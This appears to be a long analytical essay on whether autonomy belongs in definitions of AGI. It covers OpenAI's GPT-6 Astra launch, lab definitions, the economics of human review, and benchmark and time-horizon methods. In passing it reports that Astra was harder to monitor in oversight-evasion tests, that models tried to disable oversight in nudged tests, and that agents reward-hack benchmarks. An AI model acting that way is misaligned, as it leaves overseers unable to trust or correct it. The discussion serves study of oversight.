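With the clause gone, OpenAI could say it had reached AGI without affecting its payments to Microsoft. On September 3, 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, ended a press briefing on the new model GPT-6 Astra by saying "Welcome to the AGI era". Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reported that Brockman personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman replied that the term was no longer a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took this to mean that AGI had become a marketing term. Altman may have agreed. According to Hermes (2026), in *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era*, a blog post and a weak source for the remark, Altman had called AGI an "irrelevant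 marketing term" on a podcast a few days earlier.

Horne (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*, noted that the company wasn't officially calling the model AGI. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, distinguished measuring a system against a standard from making a historical claim, and treated Brockman's statement as a historical claim. The fullest quotation, in Ynetnews' *OpenAI unveils GPT-6 Astra, says it may have reached human-level AI*, supports this, since Brockman imagines people looking back in a couple of years and dating AGI to "about this time".

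Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and gave no threshold for it in any of these reports. He came closest to a criterion when he linked the start of the AGI era to Astra's ability to use a computer as a person does, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*. Forlini also reported that Brockman thought AGI had arrived in bits and pieces instead of in the one big moment he had once predicted.

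Journalists had to find a definition elsewhere, and they used different ones. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, used the Charter's. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, attributed a quite different definition to OpenAI. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* (2026) used only the second half of the Charter's definition.

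| Report | Definition of AGI | Does it require autonomy? |
|---|---|---|
| Franzen | "Highly autonomous systems" that outperform people at most economically valuable work | Yes |
| Forlini | An automated system that does all economically valuable work at least as well as people | Perhaps, through "automated" |
| TechRepublic | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | No |
| Constantin | Systems that are generally smarter than humans | No |
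| Ynetnews | A system that does a broad range of intellectual tasks at a human level or better | No |

All but Ynetnews presented the definition as OpenAI's own, past or present. Constantin's version has a basis in OpenAI's 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which described AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". OpenAI has therefore used one definition that requires autonomy and another that doesn't, and Brockman's claim is easier to defend under the second.

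Under the Charter's definition, the claim has two parts. The first is that Astra outperforms people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI has a benchmark for such work, GDPval, but TechRepublic noticed that the launch materials didn't include it. Bauschard concluded that the public evidence didn't yet support this part of the claim and called Astra "proto-AGI".

The second part is that Astra is highly autonomous. OpenAI's best example may be the model's own training. Aidan Clark, OpenAI's training chief, told reporters that engineers used to be on call around the clock to deal with hardware failures and stalled jobs. Toward the end of Astra's training, according to Ynetnews, much of the process ran for long periods with almost no human intervention, and AI systems sometimes found a fault and restarted the job within seconds. This is impressive, but keeping a training run going is a well-defined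 task with an obvious measure of success. The intervention figures that OpenAI published three days after the launch cover more varied research work, but they end in July, before the launch, so they don't measure how much help Astra needs.

OpenAI's description of how people would use Astra was less dramatic than Brockman's. Franzen quotes Mia Glaese, a vice president of research, who expected people to delegate much more complex work "with humans directing the work at a much higher level". The company described its research intern in roughly the same way. According to Fried, OpenAI also acknowledged at the launch that Astra was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. People who direct work at a higher level see less of the detail, so they rely more on this kind of monitoring.

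### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Alibaba

Anthropic mostly avoids the term AGI. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers "powerful AI", which he described in the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and able to use a computer in all the ways a remote worker can. It would answer questions, but people could also give it tasks that take hours, days or weeks, and it would do them autonomously, as a smart employee would, "asking for clarification as necessary". Amodei imagined millions of copies running at once and called them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

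Amodei's description makes autonomy part of the target as plainly as OpenAI's Charter does, but it also gives some idea of what autonomy means. The system receives its tasks from people and asks questions when it needs to, much like the trusted night-shift worker. The comparison with an employee suggests that someone manages the system, but Amodei doesn't say in his list of properties whether it accepts correction. A country of geniuses would also be much harder to manage than one employee, even if each of them were willing to ask questions.

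Anthropic has also tried to measure how far its own work has moved in this direction. In September 2026 it estimated that its model Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings, so the estimate is no more independent than OpenAI's.

The two companies' figures are hard to compare because OpenAI measured how long agents ran and how often people stepped in, while Anthropic estimated who was leading the work. An agent could lead a project and still receive many corrections, or follow a detailed plan without receiving any. Anthropic's measure is closer to the fourth level of autonomy in *Levels of AGI*, where AI leads and a person gives guidance. Both companies say people supervise, but neither figure shows how much the supervisors see or what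 they would catch.

Google DeepMind's published definitions rely less on autonomy. *Levels of AGI* grades it separately, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) sets out the company's safety plans for a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. A closely supervised system could meet that standard, because it concerns what the system can do. By 2026 the company had published an essay on what follows AGI, so it evidently doesn't regard AGI as the final stage of AI development.

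Alibaba, the Chinese technology company behind the Qwen models, doesn't either. In September 2025 its chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a three-stage roadmap to superintelligence. In the first stage, AI learns from human knowledge and acquires general reasoning. Wu thought the industry had reached the second, "autonomous action", in which AI uses tools and writes programs to assist people. In the third, AI learns directly from the physical world, improves itself and surpasses people.

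Wu's roadmap presents autonomy as an intermediate stage and pairs autonomous action with assisting people, which suggests that people are still involved. It doesn't mention assisting people in the third stage, which resembles the recursive self-improvement that OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to reach safely. The roadmap describes what AI will be able to do at that stage but doesn't specify who could stop it. Microsoft, by contrast, now says it wants a "humanist superintelligence" that stays within limits set by people.

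## Arguments for and against making autonomy part of the goal

OpenAI and Anthropic include autonomy in their targets, while Google DeepMind mostly leaves it out. Some people want autonomy in a definition of AGI because they think a system must work independently to be worth building. Others want it included as a warning, because they think the danger would come from the system's independence.

### The cost of supervision

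The economic case for autonomy is based on the idea that AGI is supposed to do work that people now do. Supervising an AI is also work, often done by someone well paid. An AI that needs a supervisor therefore saves only part of the labor, and only an AI that works alone could replace all of it.

Human review can take up most of the time a model saves. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) estimated this effect on OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks. Experts took 404 minutes on average to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. GPT-5 worked about 90 times faster than the experts, but graders preferred its work only 39 percent of the time. If an expert reviewed each attempt once and redid the ones that fell short, GPT-5 made the work only 1.12 times faster.

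Newer models fail less often, but the time experts spend reviewing results limits how much this helps. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) calculated that even an instant and perfect model would make this work at most 3.7 times faster if experts still spent 109 minutes reviewing each result.

One objection is that the effort supervision takes isn't fixed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites research in which people engaged more with checking AI output when it took less effort, and recommends making an agent's claims easy to challenge. Another is that AGI doesn't have to replace all of the labor, because a company that gets a day's work for an hour of review has saved most of it.

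### When review pays for itself

Whether that hour is worth paying for depends on what a failure costs. Suppose a task takes a person 8 hours, an agent succeeds at it 70 percent of the time, and a 1-hour review catches every failure. A person then redoes the failed tasks. Reviewed work costs on average

1 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.4 human hours.

Without review, the company spends no human time at first, but 30 percent of the results are bad and somebody has to deal with them later. If each uncaught failure takes *C* hours to deal with, unreviewed work takes an average of 0.3 × *C* hours per task. Review therefore saves time if *C* is more than 3.4 ÷ 0.3, or about 11 hours. At 99 percent success, reviewed work takes only 1.08 hours per task, but the threshold rises to 108 hours because the reviewer finds a failure only once in a hundred tasks.

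If the reviewer misses some failures, review pays when an uncaught failure costs more than

*H* + *r* / (*f* × *d*)

where *H* is the time to redo the task, *r* is the review time, *f* is the agent's failure rate and *d* is the share of failures that the reviewer catches.

| Agent's success rate | Cost of work with perfect review | Threshold if review catches every failure | Threshold if review catches half |
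|---|---|---|---|
| 70 percent | 3.4 hours | 11 hours | 15 hours |
| 90 percent | 1.8 hours | 18 hours | 28 hours |
| 99 percent | 1.08 hours | 108 hours | 208 hours |
| 99.9 percent | 1.008 hours | 1,008 hours | 2,008 hours |

These figures partly support the economic argument, since review is no longer worth its cost for more and more kinds of work as agents become reliable. But *C* is an average, and a few terrible failures can largely determine it. Graders judged roughly 3 percent of GPT-5's failures on GDPval to be catastrophic, a category that includes giving a wrong diagnosis or recommending fraud. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of time saved leave out the cost of such mistakes.

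Suppose 3 percent of failures are also catastrophic for an agent that succeeds 99 percent of the time. If an ordinary failure wastes 20 hours and a catastrophic one wastes 10,000, the average failure wastes about 319 hours. Review is then worthwhile, even though 97 percent of failures waste far less than the 108-hour threshold. The company might not find this out for a long time. It would have a catastrophic failure about once in 3,300 tasks, so if it skipped review for 1,000 tasks, it would have a 74 percent chance of seeing none and could easily conclude that review was a waste of money. If a failure could kill someone, comparing average hours is a poor way to decide whether to review.

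Imperfect review raises the threshold and prevents only some of the harm. Suppose an uncaught failure wastes 1,000 hours and the agent succeeds 99 percent of the time. Without review, failures waste 10 hours per task on average. Perfect review cuts the average loss to about 1 hour, including the time spent reviewing, but review that catches half of the failures cuts it only to about 6.

Reviewers' confidence is a poor indicator of how many errors they catch. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They felt confident even as they missed silent defects, because they ran generic checks that weren't designed to expose the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new interface helped people find an agent's errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

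A company must also know the agent's failure rate before it can safely skip review. By Lijo's rule, the company would need about 300 reviewed tasks without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 1 percent. Lijo also tested the effect of a wrong estimate by having an AI model review financial briefs. When the reviewer was told that 3 percent of drafts contained an error but the true figure was 30 percent, it let a wrong number through in 22.5 percent of briefs. When given the true rate, it let none through. The experiment covered only one AI reviewer, so people might behave differently.

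The calculation also depends on whose losses are counted. If a failure loses the company 50 hours and its customers 500, a company whose agent succeeds 99 percent of the time will skip a review that would be worth doing if customers' losses were included. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect this problem to grow because the cost of automating work is falling much faster than the cost of verifying it. They also warn that AI checkers can create false confidence by missing the same errors as the AI they check. The economic argument is therefore a better explanation of why companies want autonomy than a reason for a public definition of AGI to require it.

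Companies can also review only some of an agent's actions. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models an agent whose unreviewed errors spread into its later actions. In its example, when the expected harm from an unreviewed action is roughly a third of the cost of reviewing it, the cheapest policy is to review about a fifth of the actions, but when the harm is 80 percent of the review cost, the cheapest policy is to review nearly all of them.

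### Work that outruns human attention

Another argument for autonomy is that some valuable work requires decisions faster than people can make them, or lasts longer than people can pay attention. An agent that has to wait for people can't do this work well, even if supervision costs nothing. So if AGI is supposed to be able to do such work, it has to be able to act without waiting for people.

The pseudonymous writer Gwern uses high-frequency trading as an example in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. If a human overseer accounts for half of the delay in each decision, improving the rest of the system can at most double its speed. Competitors without an overseer would win most of the trades. Gwern admits that when a system without an overseer goes wrong, people may struggle to understand the problem and step in before losses mount.

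Fast work does need independence, but only for individual decisions. Before the market opens, a trading firm can cap how much an algorithm may buy. On long tasks, people can check the work at selected points instead of approving every step, and *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that frequent or rushed approval requests can make them worse at reviewing. An agent may therefore need to work independently for a millisecond or a week, but this doesn't mean it should be independent of the people who set its limits. Much other work, such as drafting a contract, can wait an hour for approval.

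### Gwern's argument that tools become agents

Gwern also argues that AI will become more autonomous whether or not anyone makes this a goal. A tool AI only provides information, like a navigation app that suggests a route, while an agent AI acts, like a car that drives itself there. Gwern thinks agents will displace tools for two reasons, one economic and one about intelligence.

The economic argument for autonomy is that people want results more than advice. They would rather arrive without driving than receive excellent directions, and companies that remove people from slow steps will outcompete those that don't. People may also start to make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where people play with computer help, human players at first chose most of the moves and later picked among the computer's suggestions. From around 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won because their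 human opponents made mistakes, sometimes by misclicking.

The other reason is that freedom to act makes a system more intelligent. An agent can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiment to run next. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can always do at least as well as a tool, because it can act when that helps and just give advice when it doesn't.

The economic premise is plausible but not certain. Gwern concedes that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though the pressure would remain. The short proof assumes that an agent has enough experience to learn when not to act, and it leaves out the risk of giving the agent the option to act. A bank might reasonably prefer an adviser that can't move money to one that can but has learned not to. Many of Gwern's examples of useful freedom concern choices inside a computation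 or a training process. A system could choose its own training data and still need a person's permission to send an email, so the argument about intelligence does little to show that human oversight must be removed.

Even if Gwern is right about all of this, the conclusion is only a forecast that competition will produce autonomous agents. If it will, laboratories don't need a definition of AGI that requires autonomy. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, also says that companies are making AI agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it, but presents this as a reason for concern. Some researchers hope to resist the commercial pressure by building capable AI that isn't an agent.

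### Autonomy as a warning

*AGI isn't just a technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts Gwern's forecast and argues that agency creates a distinct danger, because a system that decides to kill someone and plans how to do it is very different from one that kills by accident or through misuse. People who use the term AGI to warn of the first kind of system should therefore include autonomy in the definition, since a definition without it would leave out what they are worried about.

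This argument is a strong one for definitions that mark danger, but it gives no reason to make autonomy a research target. Similarly, a chemist has to mention explosions when defining an explosive, but isn't recommending them.

The main objection is that AI can be dangerous without being autonomous. A system that only answers questions could help someone design a biological weapon, so a warning limited to autonomous systems might falsely reassure people about the rest. *LLMs as a planning overhang*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers the view that language models used as tools are largely harmless and that governments should restrict only agents. It argues that such restrictions would probably not hold and that the tools could make agents more dangerous when they arrive.

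A definition that is useful for warning about a danger can be a bad goal for developers. If a law applied only to AI that runs without supervision, a company could avoid it by hiring someone to approve whatever the system proposes. Lawmakers would do better to base the definition on what the system could do without supervision. But a laboratory that adopted the same definition as its goal would be trying to build what the law was meant to guard against. Hendrycks and colleagues avoid this conflict by giving dangerous kinds of independent AI their own names, separate from AGI.

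### The risk of giving up control

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue against making full autonomy a goal because risks to people increase as they give up control, and a fully autonomous agent leaves them with none. They find no clear benefit of full autonomy to offset these risks. They conclude that nobody should develop such agents, and that if anyone builds AGI, people should always keep some control over it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel reached a similar conclusion about full autonomy.

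Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face considered how increasing an agent's autonomy affects 14 values, using a five-level scale. The scale runs from models whose output has no effect on what the program does next to models that write and run new code. Risks to safety, security and privacy grow with autonomy, partly because an agent with more access can do more damage if someone hijacks it. For some other values, such as efficiency, both the benefits and the risks grow.

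Their most vivid evidence is a false alarm from 1980, when U.S. computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations before people compared warning systems and found the error. This shows how valuable human judgment can be, but the people involved had a second source of information and time to consult it. Someone who had to approve a launch based on a single screen might not have caught the error.

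Risk may not always rise as people give up control. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) modeled a coding agent whose human reviewer gets tired. Beyond a certain point, sending the reviewer more actions made the outcome less safe, because a tired reviewer starts approving everything. The paper did not study real reviewers, but its result fits what Bainbridge found about attention. Giving up a little control could therefore reduce risk, though it doesn't follow that giving up all of it would.

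Mitchell and colleagues' definition of full autonomy is also open to objection. It depends on whether an agent can write and run its own code, which many coding agents already do, sometimes in a sealed test environment where they can do little harm. An agent that can only use a fixed tool for bank transfers would not count as fully autonomous, even if it ran all night with nobody watching. The definition does require the code to go "beyond predefined constraints", which helps to exclude the sealed coding agents but does not resolve the problem with the bank transfer agent.

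The claim that full autonomy brings no clear benefit is harder to refute than it may seem. An airbag has to act without approval, but it wouldn't become more useful if people could no longer change or replace it.

Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025), in *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, worry about a different kind of autonomy. They distinguish systems that achieve set objectives, systems that adapt to changes in their environment, and systems that develop their own objectives. They call AI fully autonomous if it develops its own objectives without responsible human oversight. They argue that AI that learns from human data can pick up deception and other bad traits, that a system able to replace its goals may choose harmful ones, and that existing safety methods don't reliably prevent this. They conclude that people must oversee AI, and they give no date when that oversight could end.

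They offer 12 arguments of uneven strength. One is that the OECD's count of AI incidents in the press stayed below 100 for about seven years and then rose past 600 after ChatGPT came out. The rise could reflect wider use of AI or more news coverage, and it doesn't show that autonomy caused the incidents. Their evidence that models have tried to disable oversight is more relevant, although the models did so in tests that strongly nudged them toward a goal.

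Adewumi and colleagues also answer six counterarguments, including the claim that people slow down progress. They reply that removing people would make them redundant and deprive them of a sense of value. That may be true, but it doesn't refute the claim. A better reply would be that some delay is worth accepting when a mistake could be catastrophic.

The strongest objection to their position is about its remedy, responsible oversight. They leave developers and others to decide what that means in each case, so anyone can blame a failure on oversight that wasn't responsible enough. And if people become much less reliable than the system, a rule that they must always be able to overrule it could cause harm, as the off-switch game showed. But a system can be better than people at most decisions and still have a bad goal, which is when oversight matters most. Their argument is therefore fairly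 convincing against AI that sets its own goals without oversight, but it applies much less to an agent that works alone on a goal its employer gave it.

### Workers' bargaining power

Brynjolfsson (2022), in *The Turing Trap*, argues that researchers should focus less on building AI that imitates people. Employers can replace workers with AI that does the same work, but they still need workers when AI helps people do new things. Workers who are needed can insist on a share of the wealth and have more political influence. But engineers, businesses and policymakers all have too much incentive to choose imitation. They could therefore lead society into a trap in which most people have no power to change their dependence on those who control the technology.

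Brynjolfsson also thinks imitation creates less value. He imagines that Daedalus, the inventor in Greek myth, had automated every job in ancient Greece, from herding sheep to bloodletting. The Greeks would have had plenty of leisure, but still clay pots and terrible medicine. Most of the value created since then has come from new goods and services.

Brynjolfsson criticizes human-like AI, which he distinguishes from AGI because a system that could solve every kind of problem would not be very human-like. His argument still applies to OpenAI's Charter, whose measure of AI is whether it outperforms people at their work. Adding "highly autonomous" to that measure arguably makes the problem worse, because people keep some bargaining power when a system needs their direction.

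The best reply is in *The Turing Transformation* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2023), which argues that automating one person's task can create opportunities for many others. London taxi drivers used to spend three or four years memorizing the city's streets. Navigation apps made that skill much less valuable, and taxi drivers' wages fell. But the apps also let almost anyone with a car offer rides. The United States had about 200,000 professional taxi and limousine drivers in 2018, and the paper reports that more than ten times as many people now drive for Uber.

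In their model, a job consists of a task that requires a rare skill and a task that anyone can do. If AI takes over the skilled task, many more people can do the job, and total wages can rise even though the skilled workers lose their advantage. Wages can also fall, for instance if every available worker already had the skill. Agrawal and colleagues therefore want policymakers to judge AI by its outcomes rather than by whether engineers meant it to automate or assist.

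This is a good answer to a general complaint about imitating human abilities, but a weaker one to a complaint about autonomy. The new drivers benefited because someone still had to drive, and a self-driving taxi would take over that task as well. The more completely a system can do a job alone, the less likely it is to leave any task for the people whom automation was supposed to help.

*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) questions whether there is a clear line between automating and assisting. Brynjolfsson praises Amazon for reinventing the bookstore instead of replacing its cashiers with robots, but the paper asks whether Amazon's subcontracted workers have any bargaining power. It blames an economic system that concentrates the gains from automation, not the goal of imitating people. If that is right, changing the definition of AGI would do little for workers unless ownership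 and control of the technology also changed.

### AGI as a north star

Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, object to organizing research around AGI at all. Researchers disagree about what AGI is, partly because they value different things. A shared term hides this disagreement and makes a political choice look like a technical one. It also draws money and computing power toward one vision, at the expense of other worthwhile goals. They recommend that researchers pursue many specific goals and involve more disciplines and communities in choosing them.

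They use the history of AI to show the harm a narrow focus can do. The industry invested heavily in expert systems, programs that follow rules written by specialists, while researchers neglected the neural networks behind today's AI for decades. They also criticize OpenAI's emphasis on "economically valuable work" because it reduces scientific and social questions to economic ones. One could similarly criticize "highly autonomous" for making the question of who ought to decide, for example on a loan or a prison sentence, sound like an engineering specification.

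Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider the reply that researchers could define AGI better. They accept that *Levels of AGI* avoids some of the problems by being open about disagreements, and they can't rule out a definition that avoids the rest. But they think people are attracted to AGI because it promises a single unifying vision, which conflicts with having many goals. They also think the word now carries too much hype for a careful definition to fix. Mitchell and Ghosh co-wrote both this paper and the one against fully autonomous agents, so the two are not entirely independent.

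If the field needs a single goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. This goal is at least as vague as AGI, and people would disagree about it just as much. An employer and an employee might have very different views on whether a fully automated office benefits people. Dropping the term AGI also wouldn't remove autonomy from laboratories' goals. Amodei already avoids the term, yet the "powerful AI" he describes would work autonomously for weeks.

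## How benchmarks and safety thresholds measure work without supervision

Laboratories that want AI to work alone for weeks usually measure how close they are by giving an agent a task, leaving it alone and checking the result. Companies advertise high scores on these tests as progress, but in their safety policies they treat much the same ability as a warning sign.

### How an unassisted evaluation runs

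An unassisted evaluation starts with written instructions. In OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks on ordinary desktop and web programs, the instructions might be a one-sentence request to fix a spreadsheet. Software sets up a virtual computer in a fixed starting state, so every agent faces the same files and open windows. The agent then gets its tools, which in OSWorld are a view of the screen and control of the mouse and keyboard. It also gets a limit on the number of steps, because otherwise it could keep trying forever.

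After that, nobody helps the agent or answers its questions, and asking one uses up some of the budget. When the agent stops or the budget runs out, a script checks the result, for example by comparing cells in the spreadsheet with the correct values. The script normally checks only this result, so an agent that deleted an unrelated folder along the way could still pass.

TheAgentCompany relaxes one of these conditions. Its 175 tasks imitate jobs at a small software company, and agents can message simulated coworkers, which are also language models, to ask for missing facts. But the coworkers don't supervise the agents, and no person steps in if an agent goes wrong.

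The coding tasks in METR's Time Horizon 1.1, released in January 2026, come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR (2026) expanded the set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, staff first try a new model on a small separate set of tasks, choose a suitable harness and fix any failures unrelated to the model's ability. The agent then attempts each task six times, with limits on time and on how much text it can process.

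Afterward, staff look for "reward hacks", in which an agent gets a good score without really doing the task. Software flags suspicious runs, and several people review them and change scores where necessary. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks. People therefore do a lot of work in an unassisted evaluation, but before and after the agent's attempt. Many benchmarks skip the check for reward hacks. According to Lassiter and Bent, agents often exploit shortcuts to raise their scores, and evaluations seldom detect or penalize this.

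| | OSWorld | TheAgentCompany | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 369 computer tasks | 175 jobs at a simulated company | 228 mostly technical tasks |
| Main tools | Screen, mouse and keyboard | Browser, code and internal websites | A coding harness |
| Anyone to ask? | No | Simulated coworkers | No |
| What counts | The computer's final state | Checkpoints, with partial credit | An automatic score, after checks for cheating |

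### Time horizons

A score of 60 percent means little to someone who doesn't know how hard the tasks were. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes people. A model's 50 percent time horizon is how long people typically take to complete tasks that the model has a 50 percent chance of completing.

To find it, METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR averages the times of the successful attempts, using a geometric mean so that one very slow person doesn't distort the result. It then fits a curve to the agent's successes and failures. One way to write the curve is

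*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*k*)

where *p* is the agent's chance of success, *t* is the task's length in human time, *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is exactly one half.

The published values have risen very quickly.

| Model | When METR published the value | 50 percent time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes |
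| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a work week |

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who later joined METR, guessed that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours and gave about a one-in-five chance that it would exceed 40 hours. By March, Cotra (2026) considered that forecast much too conservative, as described in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But the task set was running out of difficult tasks. The 95 percent confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's horizon was 5.3 to 66 hours, and in May METR warned that it couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

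METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks. According to the rest of its title, these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeated the figure for GPT-6 Astra from another press report, along with a doubling time of about 3.6 months.

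The trend is more certain than any single time horizon. ErnestScribbler (2026), a pseudonymous forum writer, reanalyzed the trend in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if METR's human testers were systematically fast or slow. They rose by 28 to 47 percent when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages.

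Equal multiples of task length also don't represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### Why a time horizon is not a safe running time

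METR says that its time horizon doesn't measure how long agents can act autonomously, so a 40-hour horizon doesn't mean that people could leave an agent alone for a week. The hours refer to how long the tasks take people, and agents typically finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster. An agent can also run for much longer than its horizon. If it solves a thousand separate one-hour math problems in a row, METR counts this as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

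A 50 percent success rate is also far below what most employers would accept from unsupervised work. Suppose an agent has a 40-hour horizon and *k* is 1, a value chosen to keep the arithmetic simple. The same curve then gives these lengths:

| Required success rate | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50 percent | 40 hours |
| 80 percent | 10 hours |
| 95 percent | About 2 hours |
| 99 percent | About 24 minutes |

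The last row is an extrapolation. METR doesn't report 99 percent horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the results. But it expects 99 percent horizons to grow at a similar rate to the other horizons.

An agent's failures also aren't spread evenly across tasks. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer could safely delegate many of these tasks if they knew which ones the agent reliably completes, but usually nobody knows in advance. The horizon doesn't measure how much harm a failure does, so a program that doesn't start counts the same as one that silently corrupts a customer's records.

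Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. In a November follow-up to its September post on research acceleration, OpenAI measured its agents' performance on internal research tasks. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents, working without human help, finished 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours. This suggests a 50 percent horizon of only two or three hours for such work. The agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs trained models.

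Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared company data like these with time horizons estimated from the same models' scores on other benchmarks. At 80 percent success, the estimated horizons were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal one and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam concludes that charts based on METR's data are badly misleading about what AI can do. The comparison shows that the horizon is not a reliable forecast for everyday research. It is weaker evidence that METR measured the wrong thing, because the two sets of tasks differ so much. Some internal tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses, and others may have had vague instructions that a short conversation would have cleared up.

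### Work that people grade afterward

A script can check whether a program runs, but it can do little to evaluate a legal brief or an architect's drawing. For GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues recruited professionals in 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, and built 1,320 tasks from their work. A model gets a request and any reference files and produces a finished document, spreadsheet or presentation. Experts in the same occupation then compare it with a professional's version without knowing which is which.

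When GDPval came out in September 2025, the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the professional in just under half of the comparisons. OpenAI reported 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. People design the tasks and judge the results, but the model gets no feedback on a draft. The score therefore measures how often an expert would be satisfied with a first attempt. It doesn't show that a company could do without the expert, because somebody still has to find the 17 percent of attempts that fall short.

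The Remote Labor Index, a harder test that Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released in October 2025, consists of 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as game development, architecture and video production. The average project had taken the freelancer almost 30 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work. The best agent at launch, Manus, did acceptable work on 2.5 percent of projects, and newer agents have very likely surpassed that.

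The two benchmarks gave very different impressions of AI in the same autumn, partly because the index's projects were several times longer and often involved video or 3D models. The index is also stricter than ordinary freelance work, where a client who dislikes a logo normally asks for changes and the freelancer makes them. In the index, as in GDPval, the agent's first delivery is final, so an agent whose work needs one correction to be acceptable gets the same result as one that delivers an empty file.

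Recent models still have trouble with work that requires judgment. The research group Epoch AI gave some of its staff's tasks to six models, including the two that score highest on its index of general capability. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. METR's November update also included tasks that were not scored automatically. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the evaluations that models designed for them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If a supervisor's main contribution is judgment, agents will need supervisors for longer than their time horizons suggest.

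### When asking a question lowers the score

Nobody answers questions in most of these tests, so the format favors agents that don't ask any. It can even reverse a ranking. Imagine 100 tasks, of which 60 are clear and 40 leave out something important, such as which of two files to change. Agent A always guesses. It solves 80 percent of the clear tasks and 30 percent of the unclear ones:

0.8 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 60.

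Agent B is as good as Agent A at clear tasks but stops to ask about unclear ones. If nobody answers, it solves none of the unclear tasks and scores 48. If somebody answers, the unclear tasks become clear, so it solves 80 percent of all tasks and scores 80. Agent A scores 60 either way because it never asks.

An unassisted benchmark would therefore rank A first by 12 points, while most employers would get 20 more finished tasks from B. B's score is 48 plus 32 times the share of its questions that people answer, so B scores higher than A if people answer more than three questions in eight.

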